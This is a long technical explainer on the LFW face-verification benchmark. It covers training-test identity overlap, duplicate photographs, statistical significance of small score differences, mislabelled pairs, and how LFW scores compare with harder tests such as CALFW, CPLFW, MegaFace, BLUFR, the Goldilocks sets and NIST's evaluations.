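Wu and colleagues compared faces rather than names. For each of the 12,000 images (counting repeats) in LFW's 6,000 test pairs, a separate network found the two most similar images in MS1MV2. Human annotators then judged whether each of these 24,000 new pairs showed the same person. They found 2,009 LFW people in MS1MV2, and 384 LFW images that had an exact or near copy there. Wu and colleagues give the overlap as 46.93% of LFW's people, which appears to mean the people in the test pairs, since 2,009 is only 35% of the 5,749 people in the whole database. The counts are approximate,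 because a recheck of some pairs found annotator mistakes.

Wu and colleagues then trained networks with six different losses, including ArcFace's, on two main versions of MS1MV2. One version left out every folder of photographs that belonged to an LFW person. The other kept those folders and left out an equal number of other people's. Everything else about the training was the same. They tested the networks on LFW and on four harder sets with the same people. Their published averages mostly repeat the figures for one of the six losses, so the averages below come from their individual results for all six:

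| Test set | What makes it harder | Test people in training | Test people removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | (original test) | 99.79% | 99.79% | 0.00 |
| CALFW | larger age gaps | 96.12% | 96.05% | 0.07 |
| CPLFW | different head angles | 93.10% | 92.96% | 0.14 |
| MLFW | masks added by software | 90.18% | 89.55% | 0.63 |
| TALFW | noise designed to mislead networks | 64.43% | 63.41% | 1.02 |

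Overlap made practically no difference on LFW. Four of the six networks did slightly better with the test people in the training data, and two did slightly worse. One of those two, trained with ArcFace's loss, scored 99.72% with them and 99.80% without. The networks made only about a dozen errors on LFW, so overlap could improve their scores very little. The effect was larger on the harder sets, where the networks made more mistakes.

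Errors in the training labels can cancel the benefit of having the test people in the training data. MS1MV2 often splits one person's photographs between several folders, so a network trained on it learns to treat each folder as a different person. Arnold Schwarzenegger has at least three folders. For the table's "in training" column, Wu and colleagues had merged the split folders of LFW people. When the folders were left split, the overlapping networks averaged 96.26% across LFW, CALFW and CPLFW, compared with 96.28% for the networks that had never seen the test people.

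So ArcFace broke the rule when it set its record, but probably gained very little by doing so. We can be less sure about the 2014 systems, which made more errors, so overlap could have raised their scores more. Their makers reported checking for overlap in several cases, but outsiders could not repeat the checks because Facebook's photographs and the DeepID celebrity photographs were private at the time.

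### Overlap when false matches must be rare

Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) found in *Contamination at the Operating Point* that accuracy can hide a much larger effect. They tested a network trained on WebFace42M, a set of 42 million photographs of about 2 million people. The test photographs showed 93,431 people from MS1MV3, a relative of MS1MV2. A search by a separate network suggested that 88.6% of these people were also in WebFace42M. Dai and colleagues then removed the overlapping people and some duplicates from the test, without retraining the network.

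| False match rate allowed | Matched pairs missed, everyone in the test | Matched pairs missed, overlapping people removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% |

At the strictest setting, the network missed almost 14 times as many matches among people it had not trained on. The smaller size of the test did not cause the increase. When Dai and colleagues instead cut the test to the same size at random 20 times, the share of missed matches stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%.

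Part of the explanation is that photographs of new people are harder to match at any threshold. The rest is that new people require a higher threshold. Training teaches a network to separate even the lookalikes among the people it sees, so mismatched pairs of those people rarely get a high similarity score. With everyone in the test, a threshold of 0.339 kept false matches to one in a million. With only new people, the threshold had to rise to 0.527, and many more matched pairs fell below it.

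LFW is too small to reveal this effect. The similarities were nearly the same whether or not the network had trained on the people, except among the most similar one in 10,000 mismatched pairs, and LFW has only 3,000 mismatched pairs. A negligible effect on LFW accuracy therefore doesn't mean overlap is harmless in a system that must almost never accept the wrong person.

Recent LFW scores may at least be free of overlap. The makers of WebFace42M removed people who appear in LFW, and Dai and colleagues found no more apparent overlap than false alarms would produce. DenseFace's LFW score of 99.78% came from a network trained on another part of the same parent collection. The makers also tried to remove people who appear in IJB-C, a harder test, but Dai and colleagues estimate that about 10% of its people are still in the training set. They also found considerable overlap with AgeDB-30 and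 CFP-FP, two other popular tests that the makers had not listed among those they cleaned for.

### Duplicate photographs

Copies of the same photograph cause a related problem. Two copies under one name make a very easy matched pair, and two copies under different names make a "mismatched" pair that no system should get right. In *Double Trouble?* (2024), Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues looked for duplicates within five face datasets. They computed one short code from each file and a second from the picture's general appearance, because the second can find resized or compressed copies. They then used a face recognition network to remove false alarms.

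Schlett and colleagues removed only 9 duplicates from LFW's 13,233 images, so the manual clean-up of 2007 had worked well. They removed 5,032 of 494,414 images from CASIA-WebFace and 531,018 of about 6.5 million from a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. They then tested an existing network on the datasets before and after removing the duplicates, leaving out LFW because it had so few. The error rates changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others.

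That experiment concerns duplicates within a test set. Copies shared between training and test data are potentially worse, because a network could have learned the exact image it is tested on. But Wu and colleagues trained their "removed" networks without the folders of people in LFW, which also removed the copies of LFW images. Those networks scored the same on LFW as the others, so the 384 copies can't have helped the other networks much.

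### Choosing by test score

Even without overlap, researchers can fit a system to the test by trying many versions and publishing the best. Suppose a team has 20 versions that would each get 97.3% right on an endless supply of LFW-like pairs. On 6,000 pairs, chance alone typically moves a score by about 0.2 points. If the versions made their errors independently, the best of the 20 would score about 97.7% on average, above the human figure of 97.53%, although no version is better than any other. Versions of one system share many of their mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but DeepFace needed only 0.18 points more to match the human score.

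Huang and colleagues provided View 1 for developing and selecting models, and a large search is legitimate if it uses only View 1. Learned-Miller and colleagues describe a 2011 project that tried 5,915 models of one type and 6,917 of another before combining the best five of each, but they don't say which pairs it used to select them.

Researchers later routinely chose settings and model versions by their test scores during training. Deng and colleagues consulted LFW while comparing settings for ArcFace. When Wu and colleagues retrained models with the six losses to compare published methods, they kept the versions that scored best on LFW and two other tests during training, even though their paper is about keeping training and test data apart.

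Researchers also make choices after training. Many systems process both a photograph and its mirror image and add the two embeddings. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, this raised every network's average over five tests by up to 0.17 points, but it lowered one network's LFW score from 99.82% to 99.75%. The crop matters more. FaceNet scored 98.87% with one crop and 99.63% with another. Schroff and colleagues reported both scores, but a paper that reports only the better one makes its method look stronger than it is.

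Setting the threshold on the test fold, which the rules forbid, can also raise a score slightly. The best threshold for a particular 600 pairs always does at least as well on them as one chosen in advance. The gain is probably small for a strong system, since FaceNet's threshold barely changed between rounds.

### Scores the curators corrected

Some published scores were wrong under the rules. Kumar and colleagues, for example, reported 85.29% after crediting their program with its average accuracy on 53 pairs it never answered. The curators corrected this to 84.52%, removing credit for about 46 pairs, and lowered a later version's score in the same way, from 85.54% to 84.78%. If the program had guessed on the 53 pairs, it would have got about 26 right without breaking any rule.

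A larger error affected a 2011 method that learned to compare faces by the angle between their embeddings. Its published score was 88.00%. After corresponding with the method's developers, the curators found that the developers had misapplied the protocol. The curators' own experiments suggested a true score of about 85%, a difference of about 180 pairs. Learned-Miller and colleagues do not explain what the mistake was. The method remained a popular way to compare faces.

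Learned-Miller and colleagues also note that a 2010 neural network, which scored 80.73%, does not conform to the protocols because its developers had corrected badly aligned faces by hand. Their survey lists no such corrections for DeepFace, GaussianFace, the DeepID systems or FaceNet.

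## How much does a difference of a few tenths of a point mean?

DeepFace scored 97.35% on LFW, and the Mechanical Turk workers scored 97.53% on tight crops. Out of 6,000 pairs, DeepFace made 159 errors and the workers made 148, a difference of 11. Another 6,000 pairs drawn in the same way would have given slightly different scores, so the difference is meaningful only if it is larger than that variation. A few mislabeled pairs in LFW also matter when scores are this close to 100%.

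### DeepFace and the workers

Suppose a system answers each pair correctly with probability $p$, independently of the other pairs. The standard error of its accuracy over $n$ pairs is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.21 points for DeepFace, or about 12 pairs, and 0.20 points for the workers. Taigman and colleagues' results table gives no margin of error for the human score. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 0.29 points. The gap between DeepFace and the workers is smaller, at 0.18 points. If DeepFace and the pooled workers were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

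The formula treats the pairs as independent, but people and photographs recur in them. The 3,000 matched pairs come from at most 1,680 people, and one unusual photograph can cause several errors. Suppose the pairs came in groups of three that shared a person, and errors within a group had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4, and DeepFace's standard error would rise from 0.21 to 0.25 points. LFW's rules require a standard error based on the scatter between folds, which reflects much of this effect because each person appears in only one fold. Taigman and colleagues report 0.25 points for DeepFace.

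The two scores are not independent of each other either, since DeepFace and the workers judged the same pairs. McNemar's test takes this into account. It ignores the pairs that both got right or both got wrong, because these can't show which is better. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that only DeepFace got wrong, and $c$ the number that only the workers got wrong:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

By convention, a difference is significant if $z$ is above 1.96, because chance would produce such a value less than one time in twenty if both were equally accurate. Kumar and colleagues did not publish the workers' answers to individual pairs, so nobody can calculate $b$ and $c$. But $b - c$ has to be 11, which leaves only the number of shared errors unknown:

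| Errors in common | Only DeepFace wrong | Only workers wrong | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159 | 148 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 59 | 48 | 1.06 |
| 138 | 21 | 10 | 1.98 |

For the workers' lead to be statistically significant, DeepFace would have to have made at least 138 of the same 148 errors they did. That much overlap seems unlikely, because people and software made different enough mistakes on YouTube Faces that combining the two helped. The LFW results therefore don't show whether DeepFace or the workers are more accurate.

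### GaussianFace and its margin of 0.66

GaussianFace scored 98.52%, which is about 89 errors, 59 fewer than the workers made. Even if they had no errors in common, $z$ would be 59 divided by the square root of 237, or 3.8, and any shared errors would raise it. Chance in which pairs were drawn is therefore a poor explanation for GaussianFace's lead over the workers' pooled score on tight crops.

The published margin of error seems to contradict this. Learned-Miller and colleagues list the score as 98.52% ± 0.66%. If 0.66 is a standard error, the 95% confidence interval runs from 97.2% to 99.8% and includes the human score. Lu and Tang give no margin in their paper, so the ± 0.66% presumably came with the results they sent to the curators.

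The 0.66 is more likely a standard deviation across folds. That number describes how far the score on a single fold of 600 pairs typically lies from the average. The standard error describes the uncertainty of the average of all ten folds, so it is smaller by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The formula for independent pairs predicts both, which makes it possible to guess what a published margin is:

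| System | Accuracy | Published margin | Predicted standard error | Predicted standard deviation across folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 97.35% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| GaussianFace | 98.52% | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| DeepID2+ | 99.47% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Face++ (from the company Megvii) | 99.50% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| FaceNet | 99.63% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Tencent | 99.65% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

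The margins for DeepFace, DeepID2+ and FaceNet are close to the predicted standard errors, and Schroff and colleagues say that FaceNet's is a standard error. The other three look like standard deviations. GaussianFace's 0.66 could be a standard error only if its results varied greatly between folds, for example with about five errors in each of nine folds and 44 in the tenth. If 0.66 is a standard deviation, the standard error is 0.21 points, and GaussianFace's lead over the workers is still more than three times the standard error of the difference.

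DeepFace's results table seems to mix the two measures. Its heading labels the margins as standard errors, and DeepFace's margins fit that label. But the four earlier systems have margins of 1.08 to 1.28, which are three to four and a half times the predicted standard errors. A reader who took the heading literally would think DeepFace was far more consistent than the earlier systems.

The same test applies to the workers' higher score of 99.20% on uncropped photographs, which corresponds to 48 errors. DeepID2 made 51 errors, which is not a significant difference. DeepID2+ made 32, so $z$ is 1.8 if it shared no errors with the workers and exceeds 1.96 if it shared at least seven. Face++ made 30, which gives a $z$ of at least 2.04, and FaceNet made 22, which gives a $z$ of at least 3.1. Both therefore scored significantly higher than the workers, though Face++ passes 1.96 only narrowly if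 it shared no errors with them.

### Wrong labels

A few of the errors on LFW come from wrong labels in the test itself. In their 2016 survey, Learned-Miller and colleagues counted five wrongly labelled pairs among the 6,000. The text of the *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home* page gives six, but the list below it has seven. According to the page's change log, the curators added one pair to the list in March 2017 and another in January 2018, and they apparently forgot to update the count the second time.

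All seven are pairs labelled as matches that show two different people. The database files two men called Jim O'Brien under one name, which makes two pairs wrong, and does the same with two women, Elisabeth and Elizabeth Schumacher. A photograph labelled as the skier Janica Kostelic shows another skier, Anja Paerson. One of the two pictures labelled Debra Messing shows Ruve Robertson, who has no entry of her own. The other two pairs contain similar errors.

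Wrong names matter much less in mismatched pairs. If a photograph labelled Carlos Beltran shows Raul Ibanez, pairing it with a photograph of a third man still gives a mismatched pair. The pair would be mislabelled only if the other photograph also showed Ibanez, and the curators know of no such case. They also found a few people listed under two names, such as Wang Nan and Nan Wang, but no mismatched pair uses both entries for the same person.

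A system that judged every pair correctly would be marked wrong on the seven mislabelled ones and score 5,993 out of 6,000, or 99.88%. With six wrong labels it would score 99.90%, and with the five known in 2016, 99.92%.

To score above the ceiling, a system must accept two different people as the same person in at least one of the mislabelled pairs and make almost no mistakes elsewhere. Learned-Miller and colleagues allow that this could happen by luck, but think such a system is probably "fitting to the test data in some manner". A rough calculation supports them. FaceNet wrongly accepted nine of the 3,000 mismatched pairs, or 0.3%. If the seven mislabelled pairs were no harder than these, a system with the same error rate would have only about a 2% chance of accepting at least one of them. The true figure may be higher, because people whom a caption writer or annotator confused may look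 alike.

A program could quite easily fit the wrong labels. At least five of the seven wrong pairs also appear, with the same wrong label, in View 1, the part of LFW meant for development. Three of them, including both O'Brien pairs, are in View 1's training set. A program that memorised View 1 would learn that the two O'Briens are one man and would be marked correct on two more pairs in View 2. A network trained on a large web collection might learn the same mistake, because the collection might contain the same misnamed news photographs.

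The curators have left the labels as they are. They say there are too few errors to justify the confusion of having two versions, and they ask researchers not to correct them because earlier systems did not have that advantage. This policy avoids a problem with YTF, where it is often unclear which set of labels produced a score. The seven mislabeled pairs also make little difference for most of the systems in LFW's history, since they amount to 0.12 points, which is less than DeepFace's standard error. However, they account for most of the errors made by the best current systems.

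### FaceNet's 22 errors

Schroff and colleagues published pictures of every pair counted as an error for FaceNet. FaceNet rejected 13 pairs labelled as matched and accepted nine labelled as mismatched. Five of the 13 were mislabelled and showed two different people, so FaceNet was right to reject them. That leaves 17 real mistakes, eight on matched pairs and nine on mismatched ones.

The count of 17 mistakes predates the discovery of the two wrong labels in 2017 and 2018. If FaceNet also rejected those pairs, they are among its eight supposed mistakes on matched pairs, and the true total is 15. If it accepted them, two of its answers were wrongly scored as correct, and the true total is 19.

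One of the remaining pairs shows Nicole Kidman twice, once wearing the false nose that made her look more like Virginia Woolf in the film *The Hours*. Learned-Miller and colleagues doubt that developers should train a system to get this pair right, since people rarely change so much in everyday life. Lowering the threshold enough to accept it would probably make the system accept some pairs of different people too. The top systems also make more ordinary mistakes, and according to the survey, their errors show that faces photographed from clearly different angles are among the hardest to compare.

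With so few errors left, percentages can make small changes look large. Schroff and colleagues correctly say that FaceNet reduced the error of DeepID2+ by 30%, but that is a reduction from 32 pairs to 22. If the two systems shared no errors, $z$ would be 1.4. They would have to share at least 14 errors for FaceNet's lead to be significant. Schroff and colleagues were more careful about their own models, noting that a much smaller version of FaceNet did not differ significantly from the record holder.

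### What LFW can still rank

If two systems share no errors, McNemar's test gives the smallest lead that would be significant:

| Accuracy of the weaker system | Its errors | Lead needed, in pairs | Lead needed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 47 | 0.78 |
| 97.5% | 150 | 33 | 0.55 |
| 99% | 60 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 99.5% | 30 | 14 | 0.23 |

These figures are cautious because two good systems usually fail on some of the same pairs, which lowers the lead needed to show a real difference. By this standard, most of the big steps of 2014 were real. GaussianFace was better on LFW than DeepFace, and DeepID2 was better than GaussianFace. ArcFace's 10 errors in 2018 also put it ahead of FaceNet, though it barely meets the standard if the two systems had no errors in common.

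Current systems are harder to rank because their scores are so close. Most of the models in the 2026 papers on FunFace, DenseFace and low-quality face recognition score between 99.78% and 99.85%, which correspond to 13 and 9 errors. One pair is worth 0.017 points, so the test can't measure a difference of 0.01. If the best of these models answered all seven mislabelled pairs correctly, seven of its nine errors were correct answers marked wrong, and it made only two real mistakes.

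A gap of four pairs cannot be statistically significant, however the two systems' errors overlap. With numbers this small, an exact version of McNemar's test treats each pair on which the systems disagree as a coin toss. If they disagree on only four pairs and one system is right on all of them, the p-value is the probability that four tosses all land the same way, which is 1 in 8. For five pairs it is 1 in 16, still above the usual limit of 1 in 20. For six it is 1 in 32, so the smallest lead that can be significant is six pairs, or 0.1 points.

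A system that scores 99.80% makes 12 errors, and a perfect system would be marked wrong on seven pairs because their labels are wrong. That difference of five pairs is too small to distinguish the two systems. Training also adds variation. The two networks that Wu and colleagues trained with ArcFace's loss differed by about five pairs as well.

LFW is also too small to support finer claims about a single system. If a system accepted none of the 3,000 mismatched pairs, its true false match rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. The curators also warn on the home page that the database can't support strong statistical conclusions about subgroups of people. If a system was right 97.5% of the time on a group with 100 pairs, its measured accuracy would have a standard error of 1.6 points, almost nine times the gap between DeepFace and the workers.

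When the best LFW scores were around 97%, *Benchmark of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition* already noted that little room remained for developing new algorithms. By 2016, Learned-Miller and colleagues, several of whom had built or maintained LFW, thought it was time to move on to new databases. LFW is still useful as a quick check, because a modern face network that scored 98% would probably have a fault in its training or in how it crops faces. A score of 99.8% shows only that the network has no such obvious fault.

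## Do the scores carry over to harder tests?

LFW scores carry over only in part. Modern face networks that average 99.8% on LFW average 94% on a version with larger differences in head angle and 72% on a test with identical twins. Earlier systems also did poorly when false matches had to be very rare. In 2015, software from the Chinese company Megvii scored 99.50% on LFW but recognised only 66% of matched pairs in a security test. Even so, face recognition has become far more accurate in practical use, as measured in US government tests.

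### Rare false matches

LFW has as many matched pairs as mismatched ones, so accuracy is the average of the share of matched pairs that a system accepts and the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{true match rate} + (1 - \text{false match rate})}{2}$$

Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore behave very differently. Suppose system A accepts all 3,000 matched pairs but also accepts 30 of the 3,000 mismatched pairs, a false match rate of 1%. System B rejects 30 matched pairs, and its false match rate is 1 in 100,000, so it will probably accept no mismatched pairs. Both make 30 errors and score 99.5%. But if 100,000 strangers each tried to use someone else's passport, system A would let about 1,000 of them through and system B about one.

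LFW's false match counts would at least separate these two systems. They could not show whether system B's rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 2,000, because even at 1 in 2,000 it would accept none of LFW's mismatched pairs 22% of the time. If a system's false match rate is $f$ and its errors are independent, its chance of accepting none of the 3,000 pairs is $(1-f)^{3000}$. The highest rate that would still give a perfect record 5% of the time is

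$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

This is the limit of about 1 in 1,000 mentioned earlier. To show a false accept rate below one in a million, a system would have to reject about 3 million mismatched pairs without error.

Researchers choose the LFW threshold for declaring a match to keep the total number of errors low. At that threshold, FaceNet accepted nine mismatched pairs, or 0.3% of them. Anyone who could tolerate only one false match in a million would need a stricter threshold and would miss more matched pairs, but LFW accuracy doesn't indicate how many more.

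### Searching a gallery

In face identification, each additional person on file adds another chance of a false match. Learned-Miller and colleagues give the example of an office building's security system with 901 people on file. Its software classifies 99% of matched pairs and 99% of mismatched pairs correctly. When one of the 901 arrives, about 1% of the other 900 will also pass the threshold, so the system has to pick the right person from about ten candidates who all resemble the visitor. Learned-Miller and colleagues would consider it impressive if the system picked correctly half the time, but it would then identify only 50% of visitors, despite its 99% accuracy on pairs. With 9,901 people on file, it would have to choose from about 100 candidates.

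The 50% is an assumption, and a good system could do much better. Software ranks candidates by similarity, and the right person may score far above the threshold while the other nine barely pass it. The number of wrong candidates, however, follows directly from the false match rate and grows in proportion to the gallery:

| Other people in the gallery | Wrong candidates at a false match rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 1 in a million |
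|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 9,900 | 99 | 9.9 | 0.0099 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 12 million | 120,000 | 12,000 | 12 |

A perfect score on LFW's mismatched pairs can only show that a system's false match rate is below about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would be tolerable in a small office, but in a national database it could produce thousands of wrong candidates per search.

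MegaFace measures how well systems perform as the gallery grows. Its gallery has one photograph each of a million people who serve only as distractors, or wrong answers. The people to find come from FaceScrub, a collection of 107,818 photographs of 530 celebrities. The testers add one photograph of a celebrity to the gallery and search with that person's other photographs. The system succeeds if it ranks the right person first among 1,000,001. Learned-Miller and colleagues report that several methods with good LFW scores deteriorated quickly as the number of distractors rose, although FaceNet was a notable exception.

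An invented example shows how a system can look nearly perfect with a small gallery and still do badly with a large one. Suppose that in three-quarters of searches the photograph is so clear that no stranger could outrank the right person. In the remaining quarter, each stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, independently of the others. The right person then comes first in 99.8% of searches with 900 strangers in the gallery, 97.6% with 10,000 and 75% with a million. Some real scores have been near 75%, including the 72.47% that Wang and colleagues' network reached on MegaFace without identity overlap.

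### All the pairs in LFW

LFW's photographs can form many more mismatched pairs than the 3,000 in the official test. *A Benchmark Study of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition* (Liao, Lei and colleagues, 2014) used these pairs to build a stricter test called BLUFR. Each of its ten trials randomly assigns 1,500 of LFW's people to training and the other 4,249 to testing. The software then compares every test photograph with every other, which gives an average of 156,915 matched pairs and about 47 million mismatched pairs per trial.

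When Liao and colleagues fixed the false match rate at 0.1%, the software recognised 41.66% of the pairs of photographs showing the same person. They also tested searches against a gallery of 1,000 people, with one photograph each. Half of the searches used new photographs of these people, and half used photographs of outsiders. With the threshold set so that 1% of the outsiders' photographs produced a match, the software ranked the right person first with a score above the threshold in 18.07% of the searches for people in the gallery.

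The search score is lower partly because its threshold is stricter. Each outsider's photograph goes through 1,000 comparisons, any of which can cause a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of searches, the false match rate per comparison must be about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than in the verification test.

At the time, the best accuracy on the standard LFW test was about 97%, but the two results come from different systems. Liao and colleagues tested older methods that relied mostly on hand-designed features, and trained them on only about 3,500 photographs. DeepFace was trained on millions and would presumably have done better. Liao and colleagues' results still show that software can miss most matched pairs in LFW's own photographs when false matches must be rare.

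BLUFR also contains less information than 47 million independent pairs would, because each photograph appears in about 9,700 comparisons and one odd picture can cause many errors. Liao and colleagues partly allowed for such instability by ranking methods on their average over the ten trials minus one standard deviation, which lowers the score of a method whose results vary.

### Megvii's security test

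In *Naive-Deep Face Recognition*, Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015) describe how Megvii's software did on LFW and then on a task closer to the company's business. They collected 5 million web photographs of about 20,000 people, mostly celebrities, and manually removed everyone who appears in LFW. They trained a fairly simple ten-layer network on the 10,000 people with the most photographs. It scored 99.50% on LFW, which they called "beyond human performance".

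For the second test, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of Chinese people offline to imitate a security check, and set the threshold to allow one false match in 100,000. The software recognised 66% of matched pairs, too few for the intended use. They wrote that the "beyond human" system "does not really work as it seems".

Zhou and colleagues blamed age differences for many of the failures. Some matched pairs showed the same person at quite different ages, which the training photographs rarely did. Celebrities on the web also tend to be young, smiling and wearing makeup, unlike most people in an ordinary identity check. The much stricter threshold must have contributed as well. The paper doesn't report accuracy at a looser threshold, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the threshold rather than the photographs.

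They also showed the failed cases to people. After averaging ten people's results, they found that people could solve 90% of the cases. They concluded that machines were still far from human level on this task. That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because they tested people only on pairs that the software had got wrong. People may have failed on other pairs that the software got right. At such a strict threshold, most of the software's failures were probably missed matches, and someone who answered "same person" every time would have solved all of those. The test also didn't measure how often people would mistake two different people for the same person, though the software had to keep such errors to one in 100,000.

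The result is more useful as a warning about LFW. A system with only 30 errors on LFW's 6,000 pairs missed a third of the matched pairs in a realistic security check. (Megvii has since improved. By February 2026 it was among the leading developers in a US government test of face searches, according to Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*.)

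### Look-alikes, older faces and turned heads

Other researchers kept LFW's format of 6,000 balanced pairs but chose harder ones. LFW's mismatched pairs join people at random, whereas a determined impostor would look for a victim with a similar face. Fine-grained LFW (FGLFW), also known as SLLFW, therefore replaced the random mismatched pairs with 3,000 pairs of similar-looking people that online workers found among the LFW photographs, according to LFW's home page.

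Two of the harder sets used to measure the effect of identity overlap, Cross-Age LFW (CALFW) and Cross-Pose LFW (CPLFW), make the matched pairs more difficult instead. In *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of modern network, including ArcFace, on each of three large collections of faces, then tested the resulting 15 networks on CALFW and CPLFW.

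| Test set | Change from LFW | Average accuracy of 15 networks | Errors in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | none | 99.79% | about 13 |
| FGLFW | look-alikes in mismatched pairs | over 97% | fewer than 180 |
| CALFW | larger age differences | 96.09% | about 235 |
| CPLFW | larger differences in head angle | 94.04% | about 358 |

The networks made about 18 times as many errors on CALFW as on LFW, and 28 times as many on CPLFW, though they still classified more than nine in ten pairs correctly. They handled look-alikes better than changes in one person's appearance. This is consistent with the top systems' remaining errors on LFW, many of which involved different head angles.

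All 15 networks scored almost the same on CALFW, between 95.97% and 96.18%, whichever collection they had trained on, so they may be failing on largely the same pairs. Some of those pairs could be mislabelled, as a few are in LFW. CPLFW separates the networks better, with scores from 92.92% to 94.98%.

### Test sets built to stay difficult

Many researchers responded to the high scores by making the images worse, for example by adding digital masks or lowering the resolution. Wu and colleagues wanted natural, good-quality photographs that would still be difficult. They called their three new sets "Goldilocks" tests because the sets were meant to be neither too easy nor too hard.

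Two of the sets, Hadrian and Eclipse, use police mugshots, which show people facing the camera with a neutral expression, against a plain background and under consistent lighting. Hadrian varies facial hair, and Eclipse varies brightness. The third set, ND-Twins, uses photographs taken at a festival for twins in Ohio.

| Test set | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs | Average accuracy of 15 networks |
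|---|---|---|---|
| Random mugshots | chosen at random | chosen at random | 99.82% |
| Hadrian | one clean-shaven, one with a full beard | both with full beards | 92.62% |
| Eclipse | one bright, one dark | both bright or both dark | 82.81% |
| ND-Twins | different head angle, or one indoors and one outdoors | identical twins | 71.56% |

The same networks got nearly every random pair of mugshots right, so the difficulty of Hadrian and Eclipse comes from the choice of pairs, not from testing networks on mugshots after training them on web photographs. Hadrian and Eclipse pair photographs in which one person looks different and photographs in which two people look alike, while random pairing seldom does both.

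Training data made a large difference to ArcFace's accuracy on the twins. It scored 68.55% after training on MS1MV2, the collection used for its LFW record, and 84.67% after training on Glint360K, a newer collection. The two versions were almost indistinguishable on LFW, where they scored 99.80% and 99.82%, a difference of about one pair.

The low scores do not measure how often face recognition fails in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues used a face network's similarity scores to find difficult pairs. For Eclipse, they took the hardest 1,000 matched and 1,000 mismatched pairs from each of four demographic groups, then removed labelling mistakes and unsuitable pairs by hand. Their first version of ND-Twins was so difficult that no network did better than guessing, so they loosened the selection rules. Different rules could have made the scores much higher or lower.

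Wu and colleagues did not test people on any of the three sets. Such a test would put software at a disadvantage, because a face network helped select the pairs for difficulty. Megvii's human test had a stronger form of this bias, because it used only the pairs that the software had failed on.

### Who is in LFW

A test can also be easy because it leaves out many kinds of people. LFW shows mostly adult men in public life, with few children or people over 80. Wu and colleagues used a program called FairFace to estimate race in LFW and other popular test sets, including CALFW and CPLFW, and found that white people dominate all of them. They warn that the networks with the best scores on these sets may not do equally well on other groups.

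A high average can hide poor results on a small group. Suppose 120 of the 6,000 pairs show people from one group, and a system gets six of those pairs wrong and all the other pairs right. Its accuracy is 95% on that group and 99.90% overall.

False matches within a small group are even harder to detect. LFW's mismatched pairs join people at random, so if a group makes up 5% of the people, both faces in a pair come from that group 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), or in seven or eight of the 3,000 mismatched pairs. A system could be ten times as likely to confuse two members of this group as two other people, and its LFW score would probably not show it. The large training collections often consist of celebrities too, so they may also contain few faces from the groups that the test leaves out.

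Hadrian and Eclipse include equal numbers of pairs from each demographic group they cover. When Wu and colleagues separated the results by group, the differences were large. These are the scores for ArcFace after training on MS1MV2:

| Group | Hadrian | Eclipse |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 97.17% | 95.00% |
| White men | 86.27% | 93.53% |
| African-American women | not included | 73.33% |
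| White women | not included | 65.33% |

Scores were lower for white people in each comparison, but the way the pairs were selected may partly explain this. For Eclipse's matched pairs, Wu and colleagues picked the hardest 1,000 from about 7,000 candidates for white women but from only about 1,800 for African-American men. A larger pool contains more extreme cases. Pool size can't explain everything, because African-American women had a smaller pool than white men and their score was still 20 points lower. The results show that accuracy can vary widely between groups on difficult photographs, but they are a poor guide to which group would face the most errors in everyday use.

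LFW's curators warn companies not to rely on it. They write on its home page that they published it to help research, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". They consider it too small to show that a product has been thoroughly tested. Covered faces and low-resolution images also make up only a small part of it, although both matter for recognising faces "in the wild". The curators mention one alternative, the tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement standards. They add that experts are still working out how best to test commercial face recognition.

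### The US government's tests

NIST's programme is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it keeps private, so developers can't train on the test photographs or look up the answers, as anyone can with LFW. They can still submit improved versions and see how each one ranks, but the tests are so large that a few lucky answers make little difference. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a test of searches that used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people.

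Most of those photographs are portraits taken under fairly well-controlled conditions, which makes them easier than LFW's news pictures. The results may not apply to, say, a blurred face in a street video. But the task is much harder than LFW's, because the galleries are enormous and false matches must be rare.

NIST found that the software failed to return the matching photograph in 5% of searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. Most of the improvement came in the four years after DeepFace. All the best programs in the 2018 test used convolutional neural networks, the type of network behind DeepFace, DeepID and FaceNet. So the jump in LFW scores in 2014 was an early sign of a real advance, even though the scores were a poor guide to performance in large searches.

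The 0.2% doesn't take into account how strong the match was when the software returned the right photograph. In a later report on searches, NIST (2019) estimated that for at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a similarity score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a human has to decide. This may be acceptable in a police investigation, where someone examines the candidates anyway, but not at an automatic gate. NIST attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing over long periods, facial injuries and poor images.

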